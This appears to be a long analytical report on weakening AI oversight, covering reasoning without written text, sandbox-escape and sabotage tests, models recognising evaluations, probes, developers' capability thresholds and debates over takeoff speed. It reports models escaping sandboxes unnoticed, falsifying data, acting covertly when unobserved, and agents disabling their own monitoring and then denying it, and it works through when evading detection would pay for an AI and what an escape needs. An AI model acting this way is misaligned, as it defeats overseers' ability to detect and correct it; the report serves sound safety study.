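The ratings can't simply be combined into a chance that oversight fails. If there were twenty possible problems, each with an independent 10% chance, at least one would occur 88% of the time. If all twenty depended on the same development, the chance of at least one could be as low as 10%. One problem alone would also rarely end oversight, because developers use several sources of evidence. But a single development can weaken several of these sources at once. For example, a more capable model may write less, act more subtly and recognise tests more often.

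Memory is one of the less familiar concerns. Today's agents keep their notes as text, which investigators can read after an incident. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep learning between sessions, which would change the model itself. Investigators would struggle to find out what information an agent had, and a test of last month's model would be weaker evidence about this month's.

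Taylor's personal view was that oversight in May was decent, though "not great, not terrible", and that overseers might be enjoying unusually easy conditions.

### What the Institute measured in December

Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported results from AISI's pre-release tests of new models. It found that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

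The clearest example is reasoning without text. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to a Chinese news report, ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that take a strong student up to about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. If these are 50% time horizons and the failure rate is constant, a model's chance of solving a 40-minute problem without written working rose from about 1% to 50%. On the more flexible curve that Ord later accepted, the earlier chance was about 11%.

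Other researchers found a similar change with a wider set of tests, and their estimates suggest a large discontinuity. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Even their lowest plausible figure for GPT-6 Astra, eight minutes, was more than a year ahead of that forecast, and 30 minutes would be more than three years ahead.

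The size of the jump is very uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, which left too few hard tasks to estimate its horizon reliably. The researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. This lowered its estimated horizon from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon could be anything from under a minute to about an hour. At 80% success, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was only about a minute and a half.

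The raw scores are firmer evidence of a large change. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 28% on one set of abstract puzzles and GPT-6 Astra scored 92%. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 1% to 55%, but on sudoku it rose only from 25% to 31%. GPT-6 Astra can therefore do much more without writing out its reasoning, but how much more depends on the kind of reasoning.

AISI also tested monitors that see only actions. It asked models to escape a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with safeguards off. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, reached 32%, so the rate does not rise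 with every release. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

By contrast, OpenAI found that monitors could judge GPT-6 Astra's actions better than its predecessor's. In some tests the model disclosed more about what had influenced its answers. In another it was worse at hiding what it had done, which is less reassuring because a later model may hide things better. But monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with the new model.

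When OpenAI told a model to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's own systems, a monitor that saw the full record and flagged anything suspicious caught almost all of the sabotage. But such a monitor also raises false alarms. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have 10,000 harmless cases to review daily. If they couldn't keep up, the company could make the monitor less sensitive or let unreviewed cases pile up, and either choice would weaken oversight.

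ifeng reports AISI's view that monitoring remains useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves. Its test of control over the text used explicit instructions, so it does not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Even the newest models found it hard to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words.

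### When models recognise a test

Overseers also learn about a model by testing it before release. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes the results harder to interpret. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results no longer show how it will behave in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, researchers will measure 2.5%. If it recognises 96% of them, they will measure 0.2%. Running a hundred times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%, so for a model like this, recognising tests would be a change in kind for behavioural testing.

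In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that it acted on the possibility, but there is some evidence that such awareness affects models' behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test.

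Apollo faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of Apollo's samples, and 51% at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Because of this and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

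More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff and had both models continue them in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, received 34 flags for seriously unwanted behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model wrote that it might be in a test, which is good evidence that its behaviour had improved.

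However, that check can exclude only suspicions that the models write down. A model that can do more of its thinking without text can also recognise a test without mentioning it. So as the chain of thought becomes less informative, researchers lose their main way of telling which test results to trust.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond their instructions. If a developer trained a model to behave well only in situations that seem real, the model could still misbehave in a real situation that it mistook for a test.

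Evaluation awareness also involves several skills, so one score cannot track it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found this in eight experiments on 37 open models, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Li and colleagues released a tool that measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is, which could help designers make tests more realistic.

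### A gradual decline and a step

The decline linked to pretraining has no obvious starting point. Each model predicts text a little better than the last and can do slightly more without writing out its reasoning. Monitors lose sight of the reasoning on the shortest and easiest tasks first, while longer tasks still require notes. For any one task, though, the change can be quick. Models may need to write out a plan for a 30-minute task this year but not next year. Once the useful reasoning is missing from the chain of thought, a company cannot recover it by adding more monitors, so for that task the change in what monitoring can show is one of kind.

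A developer could bring about the same result for nearly all tasks at once by adopting a design that feeds the model's internal state back into itself without first turning it into words. The model would then have no need to write out its reasoning, however long the task, and any reasoning it still wrote out would come from habit or training. A company might lose its most informative source of evidence between one release and the next, even if the new model scored no higher on a capability index.

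Unlike the gradual decline, a step of this kind requires a decision. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers consider whether to pursue a design whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and explain their choice if they release it. One company's restraint may not last if its rivals gain from such a design. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and Korbak's co-author on the 2025 paper, has warned against a race toward models that people cannot monitor. Constantin adds that the European Union's code of practice turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

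Some designs fall between the two. A looped transformer runs text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more internal reasoning without giving up text. Developers could add loops a few at a time, which would make the change gradual instead of sudden. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says OpenAI disputes reporting that a new technique may have made the model's thoughts less transparent, and denies deliberately making it write less. OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the model's greater control over its text. That statement does not cover the model's greater ability to work without text, which OpenAI's November study links to some architectural changes as well as to better pretraining.

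### Whether other evidence can make up for the loss

The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether designs that reason internally will replace today's models, and about how much it would matter if they did. Part of the dispute is whether developers can prevent harm by watching a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. If they can, they have less need to know why the model acted. This approach is more plausible for a deleted database that has a backup than for a safety study with a subtly wrong conclusion, which other researchers may rely on for months before anyone suspects it.

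Another source of evidence is the probe, a small program trained to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activations. Because it doesn't need the model to write anything, it could in principle also work on a model that reasons internally. According to Taylor's summary, developers have begun using simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods of looking inside models are not ready for most safety-critical uses.

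Even a mediocre probe could help a lot if it catches what other monitors miss. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought used to miss 10% of serious misbehaviour and now misses 50%. If we add a probe that misses 30%, and the two make independent mistakes, together they would miss 15%. If the probe caught everything the other monitor did, together they would miss 30%, the same as the probe alone.

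The main doubt is whether probes will recognise misbehaviour unlike the examples they were trained on. People label those examples, and most examples of a model deceiving its overseers come from experiments in which researchers told it to. Deception that a model was not told to carry out might look different inside the model. Advanced models may also use concepts that people don't have words for, which would make examples hard to label. The experts disagreed about how common these concepts will be and how much they will matter.

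Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) took models whose chains of thought had become less informative and trained them to put as much information as possible about their final output into their chains of thought. This substantially restored monitorability. In models whose chains of thought had not degraded, the training also helped both probes and monitors that read the chain of thought to predict behaviour on three benchmarks. The experts also disagreed about whether such training will carry over to real use, since a model might learn to write informative chains of thought only when it detects signs of monitoring.

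The experiment made models easier to monitor again after researchers had deliberately made them harder to monitor. It did not test a model that could reason without text because of better pretraining. Training could still lead such a model to write down its reasoning, even though the task would not require it. Korbak and colleagues considered that tendency the less robust of their two reasons for trusting the text.

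## Drawing fixed lines across gradual change

If oversight weakens a little with each new model, developers have to decide how much weakening they will accept before doing something different. No single release stands out as the place to stop. The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand, has the same form.

### The puzzle of the heap

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements and removes the grains one by one must still call the last grain a heap. This is the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek word for heap.

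Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the paradox of the heap. Some think a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can discover that number. Others think there is no definite answer in borderline cases. On either view, nobody can find the line by studying the sand. An AI developer can make the same mistake by reasoning that if one model is safe enough to release, a very slightly more capable one must be too.

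In everyday life, people deal with gradual change by choosing a line and keeping to it. A town with a speed limit of 50 km/h could just as well have chosen 48, and a driver at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 50. But with a published limit, drivers know the rule in advance, the police can check whether they follow it, and nobody has to argue about each extra kilometre per hour. The exact number is arbitrary only within a range, since a limit of 90 outside a school would be a mistake.

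The range of workable lines is narrow where oversight has a real threshold. A team that can review 40 code changes a day might cap new arrivals at 35 or 36, and it hardly matters which, but a cap of 45 would let a backlog grow. Where oversight declines steadily, many lines would work, and choosing one and keeping it fixed matters more than exactly where it is.

### Drift from one release to the next

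Without a fixed line, a developer may compare each model only with the last one. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises some risk by no more than 5% over the previous model. If each release adds the full 5%, all of them are permitted, but the risk slightly more than doubles after fifteen releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) and more than quadruples after thirty. A rule that limited the total rise to 20% above the original model would block the fourth release.

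Imprecise tests make drift harder to notice. If a test cannot detect differences in risk of less than 10%, and each increase is smaller than that, every model will seem no riskier than its predecessor, however long the series continues. Comparing the newest model with one from several releases ago would reveal the total increase.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a fixed reference point for one of its biology thresholds. Anthropic considers whether a model gives a team expertise that the team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote suggests that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic compared each model with the previous year's instead, every new model might seem to add very little.

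Drift can also happen across a whole industry. Under the policy, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. If every developer argued this way, each could be right about its own contribution while the total risk kept growing. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison with other companies plays a major part in deciding to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

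### How safety policies set levels

Developers' safety policies divide gradual improvement into levels. A developer describes an ability that would make some serious harm much more likely, then lists the safeguards that models with this ability need. The level at which those safeguards apply is called a capability threshold. The developer chooses where to set this threshold, so it may not match the point at which existing safeguards or oversight would fail.

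Anthropic has four.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for finding weaknesses, security against theft |
| Novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Similar protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers on the likeliest threats |
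| High-stakes sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Regular public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, outside review of risk reports |

No fixed score marks any of these thresholds. Since October 2024, Anthropic has relied on arguments that a model is far enough from a threshold instead of on tests chosen in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or lead to too much caution. The drawback is that Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, now has to judge a question that a fixed score would have settled.

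A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it wants to avoid reaching unprepared. It allows for errors in testing, progress before the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency. In an example from the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, which would use up a sixfold margin in almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last less than five months.

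In 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's results, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That is a good reason to doubt the number six, but uncertainty about a test normally justifies a larger margin rather than the removal of a fixed one.

Preparation may need the largest margin. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that wants two years' notice has to start preparing when its compute is still a factor of 81 below the line. If compute grows ninefold every six months, that factor is more than 6,500.

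Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

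### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. METR showed in May why a line at full replacement would not be enough, when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is therefore also met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

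- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power.
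- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised this definition. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition after readers pointed out that its wording could be improved. The July version also covered cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic decided that such cases would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating. It admitted that the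 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its code but that its pace of progress was steady. A lab in that position would not meet the July wording's test for acceleration. It could keep handing work to AI without crossing the line until its models could replace all its researchers. That threshold makes sense if the purpose is to detect the start of runaway improvement, but people could stop understanding the work well before a lab reaches it.

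On 2 November, in an amended prospectus (a document for investors ahead of a share sale), Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. Anthropic filed a second amendment on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said there that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

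Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that the company has met the threshold, but for different reasons. Cotra relied on progress that METR had already observed, and whether that progress is enough depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average over the previous 19 months, but the policy also requires a pace twice as fast as the fastest one sustained without much help from AI. If that earlier fastest pace was 20% above the average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest pace.

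The cause of the 2025 speed-up matters for the same reason. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up, though it thought AI was a key factor in keeping the pace high afterwards. If the faster pace of 2025 lasted for three generations of models without much help from AI, that pace belongs in the baseline, and progress would have to be even faster to count as double the baseline.

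The threshold also falls in the middle of METR's range of uncertainty, which runs from 1.3 to 3 times. If its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a company can't tell whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. To be confident of acting before a true doubling, it would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.3. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

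Including expected progress in the definition lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. It needs that ability because, as it disclosed on 2 November, it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from sharing forecasts of how future models would perform.

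The decision's practical effect is also unclear. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but acceleration is a property of a series of models, so it is hard to say which model has crossed it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

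On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was presumably a separate decision, since the threshold does not trigger a pause automatically. A pause in general release does not by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using new models for research, which is the activity this threshold concerns.

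### Cyber and biology thresholds

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and UK AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating. These results are fairly direct evidence, because breaking into a realistic simulated network is close to the harm people fear. But a test that models nearly always pass can't show how far they are beyond the threshold. Success rates on the test also gave no warning, since OpenAI's earlier model had failed every time.

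Evidence about biological weapons has to be less direct, because nobody can safely let a team try to build and release one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons, which could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. To cross it, a model would have to let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

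Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A safety margin does not remove that doubt. Suppose the margin equals the progress of three typical releases. The developer gets some notice if progress stays typical, but one release with four times the usual gain can take a model from outside the margin to beyond the line.

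When a model fails a task because it lacks one skill, testing each skill separately could show that skill improving before the model can do the whole task. However, the developer has to know which skills the task requires, and a model might find another way to do it.

### When a line loses touch with the risk

Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger of 25 AI researchers. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway improvement that people fear.

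One possible line is the share of a lab's new code that AI writes, which is fairly easy to count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported reaching 75%, a limit that might have seemed a sensible safeguard a few years ago, yet Google found no significant speed-up in its progress. Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration is much closer to the feared outcome, but much harder to measure. Developers can use both kinds of line, investigating when an easily counted figure is reached and basing the larger decision on a fuller assessment.

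Lines can also serve as deadlines for preparation. Clymer and colleagues proposed two such thresholds after a workshop with 20 participants. A lab reaches the lower one when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents seriously misusing computing power.

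The higher threshold concerns AI agents that could, with little human help, rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before AI reaches this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft by very well-resourced attackers.

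Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". No lab will lay off half its staff to test whether it has reached the lower threshold, but a rough estimate is enough for planning. They also recommend strengthening controls gradually as automation grows, so that the exact position of a threshold matters less.

Governments could instead limit the pace of progress, which would not require anyone to agree on where danger begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and requires embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, propose capping the computing power used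 for capabilities research and making labs wait before using a new model for AI research.

Limiting the pace of releases gives overseers more time but doesn't stop risk from building up gradually. If each release is 5% riskier than the last, the risk doubles in 15 months with monthly releases and in less than four years with four releases a year. A cap on computing power can also become a poor guide to risk. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, the same amount of computing power can achieve nine times as much after two years.

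### Testing whether people understand the work

All these lines are based on measurements of AI systems or the speed of their development. Bodkin and colleagues propose a line based on what people understand. They start from a 2024 statement in which an international group of scientists said that AI systems should never copy or improve themselves unless people expressly approve and take part. A lab could technically meet this condition by having someone approve changes they don't understand, but Bodkin and colleagues regard such approval as meaningless.

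In the proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models. The research may involve hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. No one person has to understand everything, but someone in the group must understand each key aspect.

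The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and good familiarity with the main findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain a model's internal workings better than the rest of the industry can. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Researchers can appeal a result.

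This approach avoids several problems with capability thresholds. Auditors don't have to forecast future models, and a model's ability to recognise a test doesn't matter, because the auditors are testing people. They can also stop work inside a lab before any public release. The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the lab's output, because a random sample of a given size is about as likely to reveal a common failure among 100,000 contributions as among 1,000.

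However, the grading also has a sorites problem, because understanding comes in degrees too and auditors have to decide how much is enough. If they compare each group only with other recent groups, the standard could slip as everyone comes to understand less. They could guard against this by regularly regrading recordings of old audits.

An audit could pass work that has hidden faults or fail work that is safe. A strict audit might halt work on a program because nobody could explain the code, even if a proof checker had verified the program's important properties. The audits also require the least knowledge about what happens inside the models, which is what people understand least. Nuclear operators already have to demonstrate their knowledge, but engineers understand the theory behind a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

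## Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

Audits, speed limits and capability thresholds protect people only if somebody sets them up in time. Many people who study AI expect to have that time because progress is gradual. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI progress is continuous, without large jumps.
2. Weaker forms of a dangerous ability therefore appear before the dangerous form.
3. People notice the weaker forms.
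4. People respond before the dangerous form arrives.

If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. Disaster could still be unlikely, since people might prepare without a warning or never need one.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known case for gradual progress is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay by an AI safety researcher. It argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build slightly worse general AI first, and even that would transform the world. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky and Christiano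 (2021), a discussion of the essay, quotes Christiano's expectation that extremely powerful AI will emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people are probably already alarmed.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related argument in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. MacAskill thought they had skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argued that during this period people could see what later systems would be like and use large amounts of AI labour to help make each new generation safe.

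MacAskill did not mean that gradual progress would be enough. In a response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025), MacAskill put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10% and called a massive acceleration of AI research the key challenge. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Bensinger's post, MacAskill also said that the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable. Collier, another critic of the book, wrote in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the point was not that "we'll definitely be fine because AI progress will be gradual".

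Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, rely on slow adoption instead. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but expect the effects on society to take decades, because people first have to build products and then reorganise their work around them. For example, electric generators brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their factories. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. The developer had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

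Slow adoption protects a hospital that can refuse a tool until it has seen good evidence. It gives less protection against AI companies' internal use of new models, which starts before anyone else can use them, or against an agent that enters the systems of an organisation that never adopted it.

Slow adoption could also hide the danger. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky predicted that regulation and reluctance to adopt new technology would keep intermediate AI systems from changing the economy much. Vaccines, for example, could already be designed quickly, and most of the delay came from bureaucracy. Economic growth would therefore look normal until a system arrived that could get around those obstacles. If he is right, people who watch growth for a warning will get it too late.

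### Ape brains and nuclear piles

The main objection to relying on continuous progress for warning is that intelligence may have critical thresholds. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates this by comparing chimpanzees with humans. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours but otherwise very similar, and it isn't missing a module for intelligence. Someone who saw only a series of brains between the two would struggle to tell which species would one day walk on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could cross a similar threshold quietly inside a laboratory, perhaps when it can automate all AI research.

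Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so it should grow more smoothly. AI Impacts adds that much of humans' success may come from language and other ways of sharing discoveries, not from far greater individual intelligence. If so, comparing individual brains exaggerates the jump from apes to humans.

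Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either, yet a fairly small change to an ape brain made that possible, along with thousands of other skills. He concluded that some designs must gain many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might find one. In his reply, Christiano explains why AI might take a different path from evolution, but not what that path will look like.

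Broad measures of AI capability have risen quickly since 2018 without any very large jumps, which mostly supports Christiano's view. But Christiano's reply also implies that properties developers are not optimising can change fast, including some that overseers depend on. For example, developers did not set out to keep models writing down their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to work without doing so seems to have jumped by more than a year of expected progress. Oversight could therefore suddenly become harder even while models' usefulness grows smoothly.

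*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares AI with earlier inventions. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved gradually over centuries. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, because a chain reaction cannot sustain itself until several conditions are met at once. AI attracts enormous effort, so it is unlikely to advance abruptly for the same reason flight did. People still disagree about whether it resembles a chain reaction.

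Even a chain reaction can give warning to people who understand it. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium produces k new ones on average. When k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago took measurements as they built the first such pile, layer by layer, and could predict roughly when it would reach that point. They knew from theory what to measure and which value mattered, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

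Continuous progress can also be too fast to give enough warning. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. It reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. If the share of jobs AI could do rose evenly, it would pass 50% after about 13 months and reach 100% less than two years later. By Clymer and colleagues' estimate of how long safety practices take to prepare, a developer that waited until 50% to start preparing would already be late.

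Bensinger, who defends the book, doubts that anyone should rely heavily on progress being continuous. In 2018, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and in 2022 said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics might raise it to 50%. Christiano then lost the bet. But the book's argument does not depend on a sudden jump, and its disaster story has a gradual takeoff. A comment on *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, quotes the book's supplement as saying that "thresholds don't matter all that much, in the end". The book's deeper objection is that success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones.

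### When the last missing ability arrives

Bensinger imagines someone who says a general can never stage a coup because the army gains only one soldier a day. But the army eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed. The ruler needs to know what the general will do then, and earlier loyalty tests only show how the general behaves when a coup would fail.

Dangerous acts may also require several abilities at once. To escape its developer's control, an AI system might have to get past security, find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid detection. Weaker forms of each ability would probably appear first, but a partial escape might not, because a system that lacked any one of the four would fail. A small gain in the missing ability could then make escape possible, and the other three might have been improving for years by then.

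GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills are similarly uneven. In Irregular's tests, it was much worse at avoiding detection than at attacking. This supports both sides of the argument. This weakness still helps defenders, and they know about it because it was tested separately. But later progress at avoiding detection could matter far more than its effect on a general score would suggest.

An AI system might also hold back on purpose. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide 95% of what it is doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while one that was sure of hiding everything would act. Suppose a system gains 1 point from a forbidden act if nobody notices and loses 19 if somebody does. On average, it gains from acting only if the chance of going unnoticed is above 95%. A system that judged its chances correctly would therefore not attempt the act until it passed that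 level. Overseers would then catch about one attempt in 20, so on average 19 attempts would succeed before the first one they noticed.

If the same system believed its chance of escaping detection was 95% when it was really 50%, overseers would catch it on the second attempt on average. Early warning of this kind therefore depends on AI systems being overconfident or not thinking about detection at all, as often seems to be the case today. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied having done so, but OpenAI found out. So weaker forms of a dangerous behaviour do sometimes appear before stronger ones, at least while systems are bad at hiding them.

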